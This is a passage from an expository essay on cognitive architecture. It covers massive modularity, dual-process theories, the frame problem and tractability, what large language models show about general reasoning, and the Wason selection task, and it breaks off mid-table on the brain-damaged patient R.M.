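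Samuels says he would have conceded the point if people with Williams syndrome had been good at every task that involves reasoning about minds and could do little else. The evidence on detecting cheaters is thinner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reason poorly about social exchange also have other social impairments. This is evidence against a processor devoted only to detecting cheaters, but not against a broader social module or damage to the social section of the library.

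Learning might be a better test. Carruthers, commenting on a draft of Samuels's paper, objected that if autistic people merely lacked information, others could teach it to them. Samuels replied that each subject might have its own storage region in the brain, and a damaged region could not hold the lessons. This is possible, but it makes the library model harder to test, because both designs now tie a subject to a particular piece of tissue. Teaching healthy people about an invented subject would be more informative. A general processor could draw conclusions from the new facts immediately, whereas a special processor would need time to develop. Quick success would therefore favour the general processor, unless the invented subject resembled something for which people already had a module.

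Carruthers also objected that a general processor would have to search through everything a person knows about minds, which is a great deal, yet people judge what others are thinking very quickly. Samuels points to chess players, who can also respond quickly despite knowing a great deal about chess, though it is implausible that anybody has a chess module. A brain that searches many items in parallel would not necessarily slow down as it stores more knowledge.

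Another test is whether simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. If a single processor does all the reasoning one step at a time, judging the colleague while working out a train connection should slow both tasks down, even though their subjects are unrelated. If neither slowed down, that would be strong evidence against a single processor, unless practice had made one of them automatic. Interference would be weaker evidence for a single processor, because two special processors might share short-term memory.

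### Fast processes and slow reasoning

Much of the evidence for dual-process theories, which divide thinking into two types, comes from experiments in which people solve a reasoning problem while remembering something else. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define the types narrowly. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run when triggered and make little demand on working memory. They include evolved modules, emotional reactions, conditioning, and skills practised until they are automatic. Type 2 processing depends heavily on working memory and lets people think about hypothetical situations.

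Hypothetical thinking requires what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which keeps suppositions apart from beliefs. A traveller who wonders what to do if the 9.15 train is cancelled must not act as if it has been. In this theory, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which Type 2 reasoning may then change.

The theory therefore places most specialisation in fast processes. *In two minds* (2003), an earlier statement of the theory, counted both inborn modules and specialised knowledge learned by a general mechanism among the fast subsystems. So dual-process theory can accommodate some of the specialised knowledge that Samuels places in his library.

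Researchers try to separate the two types by studying belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Yet across three experiments, 71% of answers accepted this argument, while only 10% accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich. For valid arguments, acceptance was 89% when the conclusion was believable and 56% when it was not. On average, believability changed acceptance by 47 percentage points and validity changed it by 32.

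Critics say that this shows two influences on one process, and Evans and Stanovich agree that the figures alone cannot establish two processes. They rely more on what happens when people have to hurry or keep something else in memory. Logical accuracy falls, as it would if the task had become harder. But the influence of belief rises, when it should fall if people were just guessing more. The extra burden seems to disrupt the reasoning that would have corrected the default answer, while leaving the default intact.

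Differences between people fit the idea of a general processor that uses specialised knowledge. People with higher cognitive ability are generally less prone to belief bias, though in one study they suppressed it only when they were instructed to reason logically. Ability also matters much less on some reasoning tasks with realistic content, where familiar cues lead people to the right answer.

This is good evidence that some reasoning draws on a limited resource and that many default answers do not. It is much weaker evidence for a single reasoner, since separate mechanisms could share that resource, as chair-making and canoe-making share tools. The single central working-memory resource that Evans describes could be shared in this way. Carruthers argues in *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)* that sensory-based working memory fully explains the role of fluid intelligence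 in reasoning ability. If he is right, the differences between people give no separate evidence of a central workspace for abstract thought.

### Whether "System 2" is one mechanism

Many writers call the two types of processing System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich have given up these labels because they wrongly suggest that there are exactly two systems. They say that several cognitive or neural systems may underlie each type. *The dual-process turn* (2016) observes that Carruthers still speaks of an intuitive system and a reflective one. According to *The fragmentation of reasoning*, many theorists now accept that System 1 is a collection of systems but still treat System 2 as a single ability that works one step at a time.

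System 2, like System 1, may consist of several parts. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* argues that deliberation serves several functions: response control, response generation, response justification and regulation. A person might hold back a first answer without finding a better one, or find reasons for an answer that came from intuition. Response generation is the function closest to searching for a plan. One mechanism could perform all four functions, but a finding that people are deliberating wouldn't show that one does, or which functions are involved.

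A more radical objection is that the two types differ only in degree. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* describes proposals that fast and slow thinking involve the same processes, but differ in how much working memory they use and how automatic they are. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to keep the distinction, and treat reasoning as a decision based on several cues. On this view, someone judging the argument about cigarettes might weigh its logic against the believability of its conclusion within a single decision.

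Evans and Stanovich reply that people can reason more or less carefully without reasoning and intuition being the same thing. They call such differences "modes" of Type 2 thinking. They also reject the idea that intuition is always wrong and reflection always right. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, finds no solid ground for assigning particular responses only to intuition or only to reflection. People who have to answer immediately while remembering something else still often give the logically correct answer.

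Other evidence suggests that apparently intuitive logical judgements may need working memory after all, and so may depend on controlled reasoning. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* discusses experiments in which people judged either whether arguments were valid or how much they liked them. In both tasks, people with less working memory available found it harder to distinguish valid from invalid arguments.

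These findings make it harder to tell the two types apart by people's answers. Grayot, Beck and Heijmeskamp (2024), in *Dual process theory and the challenges of functional individuation*, conclude that the theory is most defensible if it treats the two types as real things in the mind, but that the usual reasons for dividing them this way need more justification. Even a clear division would not show that the mind has a general reasoner. Mercier and Sperber (2009), in *Intuitive and reflective inferences*, make a similar distinction within a massively modular mind. They think reflective inference exists mainly to produce and evaluate arguments between people, and only secondarily to help individuals think things through.

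### Reasoning skills that people learn from one another

People could have a general reasoner even if biological evolution had not built one. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture gives people mental mechanisms as well as beliefs. The All Souls College page *Professor Cecilia Heyes* lists imitation, mindreading, language, morality and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) among the abilities she studies. She regards many of these as "cognitive gadgets", mechanisms that people acquire through cultural learning and that cultural evolution shapes over generations.

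Reasoning skills might develop the way reading does. Children learn to read from people who already can, and with practice it becomes automatic. Similarly, a child whose teachers keep asking "what if that weren't true?" may acquire a habit of making suppositions and testing them, and then apply it to homework, friendships and train times. The habit would have general uses, even though nothing had evolved specifically for it.

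Many of Heyes's examples have a narrower subject, such as other people's minds, so applying the idea to a general reasoner extends it beyond those examples. But Heyes also counts causal reasoning as a gadget, and people can ask about the causes of almost anything.

On this view, unlike the library model, learning changes the processor as well as the knowledge it uses. It is hard to tell which of the two has changed in a given case. A child who has learned to look for counterexamples may have acquired a new mechanism, or may have stored an instruction that an older mechanism follows. Finding a change in the brain does not settle the question by itself, because storing a fact also changes the brain.

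A learned skill can also be partly evolved, since natural selection may have favoured children who picked it up easily. Heyes's account also relies on associative learning, which links any kinds of things that regularly occur together. So it still requires a general mechanism from the start, though a mechanism that learns associations can't necessarily plan.

Comparisons between cultures could test whether teaching builds a general reasoner. Evans and Stanovich mention differences between holistic thinking in Eastern cultures and analytic thinking in Western ones, but they treat these as different ways of using Type 2 thinking. If teaching built the ability itself, people who missed that teaching should be unable to reason that way even when they tried. Teaching might also produce separate techniques, such as listing pros and cons or working backwards from a goal. Each would apply to many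 subjects, but none would be a general reasoner.

### Which view comes nearest to retargetable search

Dual-process theory comes nearest of the three views. Evans and Stanovich write that only Type 2 processing has "flexible goals", and that thought experiments help people make rational choices. The experiments on belief bias contain a small case of redirection. Instructions to reason logically change the participants' goal and their answers, although the arguments and what people know about cigarettes stay the same.

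That supports the claim that people can redirect their reasoning from one way of judging an argument to another, but it doesn't show that they can direct it at almost any goal. The tasks cover a fair range of subjects, which is some evidence that the process handles any subject.

The other three claims remain assumptions. Reasoning can draw on a shared working memory without being a single mechanism. A change in people's answers doesn't show that the process behind them is goal-neutral. The belief-bias tasks give people a conclusion to assess, so people don't have to find a plan. Even when reasoning is slow and needs working memory, a person may be following a memorised method step by step rather than searching.

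Samuels's model makes the processor general in subject matter but allows for more than one. It does not specify which goals a processor accepts or whether it searches for plans. Heyes's view mainly bears on where a general planner would come from. If people learned to plan in this way, many adults could have a retargetable search process that was not part of the mind's evolved design, and people with a different upbringing might not have it.

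## Whether tractable reasoning must be encapsulated

A general reasoner, whether evolved or taught, would have to reach its conclusions in the time a brain has. Fodor and Carruthers both doubted that a computational system could do this if it had access to everything a person believes. Their doubt stems from a problem researchers met when they tried to make computers reason about actions.

### The frame problem

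In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty in representing actions in logic. Suppose a program has rules stating that painting a thing changes its colour and that moving a thing changes its position. It paints a red chair blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can deduce that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour. Programmers could add a rule that moving a thing doesn't change its colour, but they would need such a rule for almost every combination of an action and a property, which would mean nearly 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

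This is the frame problem in its narrow sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved it by finding ways to state the general default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of deciding what is relevant. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon in it, but the teapot and the temperature of the room haven't changed. A simple robot could check all its beliefs after every action, but one that knew as much as a person would have to search an enormous store each time it turned a motor.

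Even that search might miss something, because some beliefs matter only in combination. "The cup has moved" implies nothing about the spoon without "the spoon is in the cup". A thousand beliefs form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits. *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva* (Carruthers, 2008), the Spanish translation of an English chapter, gives a similar calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. A truth table can show whether beliefs are consistent by listing every combination of true and false, so a table for 138 beliefs has 2^138 lines. A machine that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years.

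People know far more than 138 things, so they cannot be checking everything. They must consider only what is relevant, which depends on what they are doing. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now bare. Programmers could list what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this requires a further judgement of relevance, and so on without end.

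Most programs that reasoned with stored sentences used what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They changed the beliefs that an action obviously affected and left the rest alone. A robot that did this would update the position of the cup but might forget the spoon. People make similar mistakes, as when a novice at chess overlooks an obvious threat. Fodor replied that saying people take shortcuts doesn't solve the problem, because a theory must still explain how a shortcut picks out the right things. He is right, but since people make mistakes, the theory only has to explain how they find what matters fairly often.

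### Opposite conclusions from the same problem

Fodor held that belief fixation in central thought is isotropic and Quinean. He concluded that the computational theories of his day could not explain it, and wrote in 1983 that global systems are "per se bad domains for computational models", at least the sort of models that cognitive scientists were used to.

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor based this on the premise that each step of a classical program depends only on the form of a symbol, meaning its parts and their arrangement. A symbol's form doesn't depend on its context, just as a word's spelling doesn't depend on the words around it. But a lack of wind tomorrow would complicate a plan to sail to Chicago and not a plan to drive there, and a process that responded only to the form of "there will be no wind tomorrow" could not distinguish the two cases.

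Wilson denies that computation is local in this way. A symbol for A and a symbol for "if A, then B" will produce B only in a system that has a rule for combining them, so even this simple step depends on the wider system. A program could also take a whole plan as its input, and then the plan's simplicity would depend on the form of that input. This removes the supposed conflict between local computation and global thought. But Fodor's worry still applies to the size of the input, which might have to include everything the person believes.

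*Holism Without Tears* argues that one can accept some of Fodor's main assumptions without sharing his pessimism, and that the success or failure of psychological theories will settle whether central processes can be explained. This seems right, because the problem is one of size and somebody may find a way around it.

Carruthers starts from the same difficulty but concludes that thought must be modular. He argues that if the mind computes, and no computer could reason feasibly with access to everything, then the mind must divide its reasoning among parts that each use only a little information. In *On Fodor's Problem*, he appeals to engineering for support: "Modularism is now routinely assumed by just about everyone working in artificial intelligence". He says that anyone who disagrees must claim either that minds do not compute or that nobody has any idea how they do.

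In the later chapter Carruthers presents this as an induction. Within about a dozen years, nearly everyone in AI had come to use some kind of modular design, because they had found that they needed it to build systems that worked. He concludes that real agents are probably modular too.

The induction relies on a generous way of counting modular systems. Many psychologists would call SOAR, a program designed by the computer scientist Allen Newell, non-modular because it can learn to make decisions about many subjects. Carruthers counts it as modular because, while working on a goal, it can use only the information in that goal's "frame". The contents of a frame can change, but he requires only that the program be limited to whatever the frame contains at the moment. Someone looking for a single planner that accepts many goals would consider SOAR a promising example.

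### The argument from tractability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Carruthers's argument into five steps:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Every mental computation must be tractable, which means that a brain can complete it with the time, energy and other resources it has.
3. Only a system that lacks access to at least some of the information outside it can compute tractably.
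4. So the mind consists entirely of such systems.
5. So the mind is probably massively modular.

Fodor would resist the first step, at least for central thought. The second step is hard to dispute. Carruthers points out that its requirement is stricter than the computer scientist's notion of tractability, because a person often has only seconds or minutes to reach a conclusion. A calculation that a computer scientist would call tractable might still take a brain too long.

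The third step is the weakest. To support it, Carruthers supposes that a program can look at any item in memory. The program would then need an instruction for what to do after looking at each one, and these instructions would have to differ for it to respond to context, so it would become hopelessly complex. Carruthers adds that he does not accept the argument exactly as it stands, and there is a good reason not to, which is that a single general rule can cover any number of items. For example, "if there is a belief that something is in the cup, change that thing's location too" works for spoons, teabags and coins.

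Samuels (2005), in *The complexity of cognition*, made the more basic objection that a tractable system can have access to everything, even though it can't consult everything while it works. Suppose a library has a million books in alphabetical order. A reader looking for one title can compare it with the book in the middle, rule out half the books, and repeat with the rest. After about 20 comparisons only one book is left, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The reader had access to every book but only needed to look at about 20 of them.

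An internet search engine does something similar on a larger scale. Given "banana" and "mandolin", it finds the pages that mention both, out of billions, in a fraction of a second. As the entry on the frame problem points out, this disproves the claim that only encapsulated processes are tractable, but it doesn't explain relevance. The search engine can find everything about bananas and mandolins once somebody has asked, but it is harder to explain how a thinker working on some other problem would realise that bananas and mandolins were relevant to it.

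An index with links between its entries would partly explain how people connect distant beliefs. A biologist who looked up natural selection might find that it needs a very long time, follow a link to the age of the Earth, and then another to how long the Sun has been shining. Each step is a quick search that doesn't require surveying everything the biologist believes. The method fails when an intermediate link is missing, but people often miss distant connections too.

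Carruthers came to accept that the argument needed repair. His chapter discusses simple heuristics, rules that reach a decision from very little information. For example, if someone is asked which of two German cities is larger and has heard of only one, they can choose that one. This rule does very well, even against much more elaborate methods. A rule that stops after one fact keeps the computation small even if a million other facts are available. Carruthers concludes that research on such rules undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity, at least as philosophers usually understand the thesis.

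### Narrow-scope and wide-scope encapsulation

Carruthers's solution was to let a module use some outside information, but not all of it. He calls this wide-scope encapsulation, and Fodor's stricter kind narrow-scope. For example, the forager's mushroom mechanism would be wide-scope encapsulated if it could use the memory of a neighbour's illness but not opinions about taxes.

The phrase "not all of it" could mean that some information is permanently out of the system's reach. Samuels's objection still applies to this reading, because a system can be fast without any such barrier. The phrase could also mean that the system cannot use all the information on any one occasion. Tractability requires something like this, but the library reader meets the requirement while having access to every book.

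The argument does not lead to modules on either reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that modules may have to be wide-scope encapsulated, but notes that a wide-scope encapsulated system need not be a module. For example, a single reasoner might plan for every goal and use everything the person has ever learned, but have no access to the intermediate steps of vision. It would be wide-scope encapsulated because it could not use some of the information in the mind. The general processor in Samuels's library model could be wide-scope encapsulated for the same reason. Carruthers's conclusion that the mind consists entirely of wide-scope encapsulated systems is therefore compatible with the kind of reasoner he set out to exclude.

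The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that "encapsulation" is a misleading name for such a weak property. Dustin Stokes and Vincent Bergeron pointed out that the weaker requirement also makes modularity less able to explain why brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, because it lets modules draw on one another's information.

### Whether encapsulation explains speed at all

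In *How Is Perception Tractable?*, Brooke-Wilson (2023) questions the link between encapsulation and tractability in perception, where it seemed most secure. Vision can build a detailed picture of the world from poor input in milliseconds, and one common explanation is that it saves time by ignoring what the person believes. Brooke-Wilson replies that perception faces much deeper computational difficulties than access to information, and that these may make the difficulty of access irrelevant. On this view, encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability.

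Brooke-Wilson's article is about perception, but its conclusion also holds for reasoning. Encapsulation is not necessary for tractability, as the indexed library shows, and it is not sufficient either. Even a module sealed off with only 138 beliefs would never finish checking them line by line in Cherniak's truth table. It would need a better method, which might also help a system that was not sealed off.

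Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, are more sympathetic to the link. They hold that encapsulated modules guarantee tractability and that theorists who give up encapsulation lose the guarantee. In their model, each module responds to only a few of the bits, or yes-or-no facts, that represent a situation. A module that uses five bits has only 2^5 = 32 cases to handle, so it must be quick. The guarantee holds only if the number of bits is small, since a module that used 138 bits would have as many cases as Cherniak's table has lines.

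But something has to determine which five bits each module uses. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five bits out of 100, and the selection has to be made for every module. Defenders of massive modularity attribute it to evolution. Rich and colleagues prove that the general problem of finding a set of modules that does well enough across a range of situations is itself intractable. They show that a fast method for this problem would also solve a well-known hard problem, which resembles seating everyone at tables of three when only certain trios get on. No known method for the seating problem stays fast as the number of guests grows.

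Rich and colleagues also show that a reasoner that searches every option for the best action would evolve easily, because one short program can describe it. But it would be far too slow to use. Massive modularity therefore shifts the difficulty from reasoning to evolution without reducing it.

This result leaves open the possibility that modules evolved. It concerns a method that would work for every possible environment, whereas humans evolved in one particular world, which, as Rich and colleagues acknowledge, may have been unusually easy to adapt to. But their proof weakens the claim that modularity has solved a problem that its rivals have not. They suspect that evolution did only part of the adapting and left minds able to set up their own strategies for choosing actions.

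### What later AI systems show

In 2003 Carruthers set neural networks aside, writing that their successes were mostly in pattern recognition and that there were reasons of principle to think they could not explain structured thought or learning from a single example. This was a reasonable description of the networks of the time. Since then, large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have learned to write software, prove theorems and answer questions about law or cooking. Their designers do not give them separate components for physics, biology and other people's minds.

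*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate over whether this success reflects human-like abilities or shallow pattern matching. The tractability argument does not depend on the outcome of that debate, because it concerns what a system with broad access to information can compute in a reasonable time.

Most of these models rely on a procedure called attention. For each word in a text, the model calculates how much each earlier word should influence its processing of that word. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 such pairs, as many as there were pairs of beliefs, and a computer can process them in a fraction of a second. The model repeats the procedure in many layers, which lets several words have a joint effect without the model checking all 2^1000 subsets. A remark about the Sun at the start of a text can therefore affect what the model writes about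 finches at the end, although nobody has labelled the remark as relevant.

A model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, and it need not use all of them at once. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one word. Its training largely determines which parameters it uses. As Samuels argued, a system can have a large store of information available and use a small part of it. Training may have produced specialised parts within the network, as a defender of modularity could reply, but specialised parts need not be encapsulated, and these pass information to one another through a shared channel.

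Language models can still misjudge what is relevant. *ProRAC* (2025) tested how well they track a series of actions and found errors related to three old problems in AI. The models sometimes failed to update the state of a relevant object. They missed indirect effects, such as a spoon moving along with the cup it is in. They also overlooked conditions that an action requires, as a robot would if it tried to open a locked cupboard.

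*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) studies the car wash problem, which asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Accuracy was 100% with a ten-line prompt that set out a method of reasoning, but only between 0% and 30% with the same method in a 60-line prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The car wash result is still useful because the longer prompt did not remove any of the model's knowledge about cars, yet the model often failed to use it, much as the chess novice fails to use what is visible on the board. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests models by turning the frame problem into a prompt in ordinary language. A written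 test like this is easier in one respect than the robot's task, because whoever writes the prompt has already left out most of the world.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defends a different objection to neural networks, which Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised in 1988. They argued that networks do not explain why anyone who can think that Ann trusts Bob can also think that Bob trusts Ann. If the objection is sound, networks may be a poor model of human thought, but they would still be a counterexample to the claim that reasoning with broad access to information must take too long.

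Large language models also count against Fodor's pessimism, though less directly, because his argument was mainly about programs that apply rules to sentence-like symbols, and networks work differently. But they show that some physical systems can compute responses that depend on a wide and open-ended context, which is much of what he found mysterious. They do not do everything he thought central systems do. Attention covers only the text the model is currently processing, and a model that contradicts what it wrote in an earlier conversation has not weighed each claim against everything else it has learned.

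If Carruthers's induction from AI were repeated today, it would favour a general design, because engineers trying to build working systems have stopped building a separate part for each subject. The induction would still be weak evidence about people, as it was in 2003. Engineers choose designs that suit their chips and can train systems on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas a brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far fewer words. So even if a general reasoner is possible, humans might not have evolved one.

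## Whether reasoning depends on content: the Wason selection task

Even if a general reasoner could work quickly enough, people might not reason with one. If they do, and it applies the same logic to every subject, then problems with the same logical form should be about equally hard. Psychologists have tested this prediction with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966 to find out whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule false.

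### Four cards

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The task is to pick only the cards that one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

Only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. The correct choices are therefore the D, which might have another number on its back, and the 7, which might have a D. The K is irrelevant because the rule covers only cards with a D, and the 3 is irrelevant because no letter on its back could break the rule. In a rule of the form "if P, then Q", the D is P and the 7 is not-Q.

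Most people pick the D alone, or the D and the 3. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments to find how often people made each of the four main selections. With abstract rules like this one, 19% of these selections were correct, compared with 29% for everyday rules, such as one linking destinations to means of transport, and 64% for deontic rules, which state what people may or must do. One deontic rule is that anybody drinking beer must be over 19. If the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people pick the beer and 16 cards, which are again P and not-Q.

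People find some reasoning problems harder than others with the same logical form but different content. Psychologists call this the content effect, and they disagree about which feature of the content produces it.

### Looking for cheaters

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed an evolutionary explanation. Social exchange is cooperation in which each side gives the other something. Cheaters take the benefit without giving anything in return. Social exchange cannot evolve in a species whose members fail to notice cheaters, because anyone who kept dealing with them would give and get nothing back. Detecting cheaters is thus one of the recurring ancestral problems for which Cosmides and Tooby expect a specialised mechanism. Cosmides predicted that people automatically check anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not paid the cost. When the rule is "if you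 take the benefit, you pay the cost", these are the P and not-Q cases, so looking for cheaters gives the logically correct answer.

The usual explanation at the time was familiarity, the idea that people have met under-age drinkers and so can easily think of an example of rule-breaking. To exclude this explanation, Cosmides invented rules from fictitious cultures, such as "if a man eats cassava root, he must have a facial tattoo". One story made the rule a social contract by presenting the root as a rationed benefit that men had to earn and the tattoo as the requirement for it. Another story made the same sentence a description by explaining that men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without them, and might be eating whatever grew nearby. Each of 24 Harvard students solved one unfamiliar contract, one unfamiliar description, an abstract problem and a familiar problem about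 travel. In a second experiment, with 24 other students, the contract was a private bargain instead of a law.

About three quarters chose P and not-Q for the unfamiliar contract, and about a quarter did for the unfamiliar description. Familiarity cannot explain that gap. To test whether talk of costs and benefits simply helps people reason logically, Cosmides ran two more experiments with the contracts reversed, as in "if a man has a facial tattoo, he eats cassava root". The logically correct choice is still P and not-Q, now the tattooed man and the man who eats no cassava. Neither can have cheated, since the first has met the requirement and the second has taken nothing. The possible cheaters are the man without a tattoo (not-P) and the man who eats cassava (Q).

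The results of all four experiments were as follows, as percentages of the 24 students in each:

| Problem and answer | Standard law | Standard bargain | Switched law | Switched bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar contract: P and not-Q | 75 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar contract: not-P and Q | 0 | 0 | 67 | 75 |
| Unfamiliar description: P and not-Q | 21 | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| Abstract rule: P and not-Q | 25 | 29 | 12 | 33 |
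| Familiar travel rule: P and not-Q | 46 | 38 | 50 | 58 |

Only one of the 48 students who saw a switched contract gave the logical answer. This is good evidence that they were not applying formal logic to the sentence, but weaker evidence for a mechanism devoted to detecting cheaters. The students had already read in the story that men must earn their cassava, and a general reasoner who understood this would check the same two men however the sentence was worded.

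Gigerenzer and Hug (1992), in *Domain-specific reasoning*, obtained a similar reversal without rewording the rule. One rule was that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Either the employee or the employer can cheat. Participants who took the employee's perspective looked for people who had worked (P) and people who had received no day off (not-Q). Those who took the employer's perspective looked for people who had not worked (not-P) and people who had taken a day off (Q). Across six studies of this kind, including theirs, 48% of 412 participants with the standard perspective chose P and not-Q, and 3% chose not-P and Q. Among about 380 with the reversed perspective, 4% chose P and not-Q, and 45% chose not-P and Q.

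A fixed logical procedure would not produce this reversal, but a procedure for detecting cheaters would. So would a general process that searches for whatever would harm the person whose side the participant has taken. When participants switch sides, their goal changes, and so does the evidence they look for.

### Cheating, permission and danger

Cosmides and Tooby's research group, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, pointed out that all the early participants lived in industrialised countries. In 2002 Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides reported giving a version of the task to the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar picked the two cards that could reveal a cheater about as often as Harvard students did. The two groups differed mainly in how often they also picked the other cards. This makes it unlikely that people learn to detect cheaters at school,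 but they might still learn it from sharing and trading, which people do everywhere.

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a set of rules about permission in general. One is that somebody who has not met the precondition must not take the action, which would lead people to check the sixteen-year-old in the bar. Cheng and Holyoak tested this with an abstract permission rule: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. On this problem 61% of participants chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the comparison was unfair, because only the permission problem mentioned an authority checking the rule and stated the rule twice.

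Cheng and Holyoak also had some evidence from teaching. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* (2018), a longer version of Ragni and colleagues' meta-analysis, reports that lessons on the nature of obligations improved performance on the task, while training in formal rules of logic did not. This kind of knowledge is specialised, but it covers licences, parents' rules and library cards as well as exchange, and people can learn more of it.

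In 2010, Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Tooby tried to separate detecting cheaters from reasoning about permission in general. They kept a permission rule but varied the circumstances. Fewer people found the violations when breaking the rule brought no benefit, when it could happen only by mistake, or when the situation made cheating difficult. These results count against a general procedure for reasoning about permission, which should work equally well in all these cases. But the changes also made violations less interesting and harder to picture, which could reduce success even if the mind has no mechanism for detecting cheaters.

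People also do well with precaution rules, such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, you have to wear a safety mask", even though these involve no exchange. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) gives success rates of 65% to 80% for both precaution rules and social contracts, compared with 5% to 30% for abstract and descriptive rules. Cosmides and Tooby think that a separate mechanism deals with hazards. This is possible, but if theorists can add a mechanism for every kind of rule that people handle well, success on the task alone cannot show that any of those mechanisms exist.

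### Whether the task measures reasoning

Sperber, who proposed massive modularity, is also one of the main critics of this evidence for it. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) argues that people choose the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the rule. A thought is more relevant the more a person learns from it and the less effort it takes to process. People usually understand "if P, then Q" as being about cases with both P and Q, so those cards seem relevant. To make people choose P and not-Q, an experimenter must make that combination easy to imagine and worth finding out about.

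A small change to the abstract rule has this effect. Suppose the rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it does *not* have a 3 on the other. A card now breaks the rule if it has a D and a 3, both of which the rule mentions. People again tend to pick the D and the 3, which is now the correct choice.

Sperber and colleagues also improved performance without using a negative. In one of their stories, a machine prints a number on the front of each card and a letter on the back, but it has been printing an A behind some 6s instead of an E. Somebody repairs it and announces that if a card has a 6 on the front, it has an E on the back. The obvious worry is that some 6s still have an A behind them, so the cards to check are the 6 and the A, or P and not-Q. Many more people choose correctly when the rule comes with a story like this, although nobody in it takes a benefit or owes anything.

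The same approach can make people fail with deontic rules. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, gave the same participants a rule both as a description and as a requirement. With either form, changing which cases mattered in the story changed whether people mostly chose P and Q or mostly chose P and not-Q. So a deontic rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

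One of Cosmides's own observations also suggests that people bring a good deal of understanding to the task. In some pilot studies, she forgot to specify that one side of a bargain received its benefit before it had to pay. Participants then checked only the person who had accepted the benefit and ignored the one who had not paid. Several explained that if someone turned up without payment, the other person would keep the goods, so no cheating could occur. Cosmides takes this as sophisticated reasoning about exchange, but one would equally expect it from people who work out what is going on in a story and then look for trouble.

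Defenders of cheater detection replied that the specialised mechanism acts first and pre-empts general comprehension. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, argued instead that comprehension pre-empts other kinds of inference, which makes the task a poor tool for studying them. They do not claim to have shown that people lack a mechanism for detecting cheaters, and in another paper they consider how to test for one properly. Their criticism substantially weakens the argument from success rates, because it explains high and low scores on abstract and deontic rules alike.

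Fodor objected in 2000 that the two versions are not the same task. In the version with letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true. Nobody doubts the rule in the beer version, and a sixteen-year-old who drinks does not make it false. The law requires drinkers to be old enough, so anyone enforcing it has an immediate reason to check people who are too young. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* similarly notes that participants in the deontic version evaluate the cases, not the rule.

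Cosmides had reduced this difference by asking participants to look for violations in every problem, including the descriptive ones. She could not remove it completely, because an exception to a description still suggests that the description is false. The study of a brain-damaged patient made a fairer comparison by using two rules that were both requirements.

### The patient R.M.

In 1974 a bicycle accident damaged the brain of a 25-year-old man whom researchers call R.M. It injured the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the front of the temporal lobes on both sides. It also cut off the main input to both amygdalas, structures involved in emotion. R.M. had severe amnesia for his earlier life, but his verbal IQ of 92 and non-verbal IQ of 102 were in the normal range.

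Stone and colleagues gave R.M. 18 social-contract problems and 23 precaution problems. The two sets had the same logical form and almost the same average length, about 154 words. In a comparison group without brain damage, 37 people answered each problem. The scores were:

| Percentage correct | Social contracts | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 38.9 | 70.0 |
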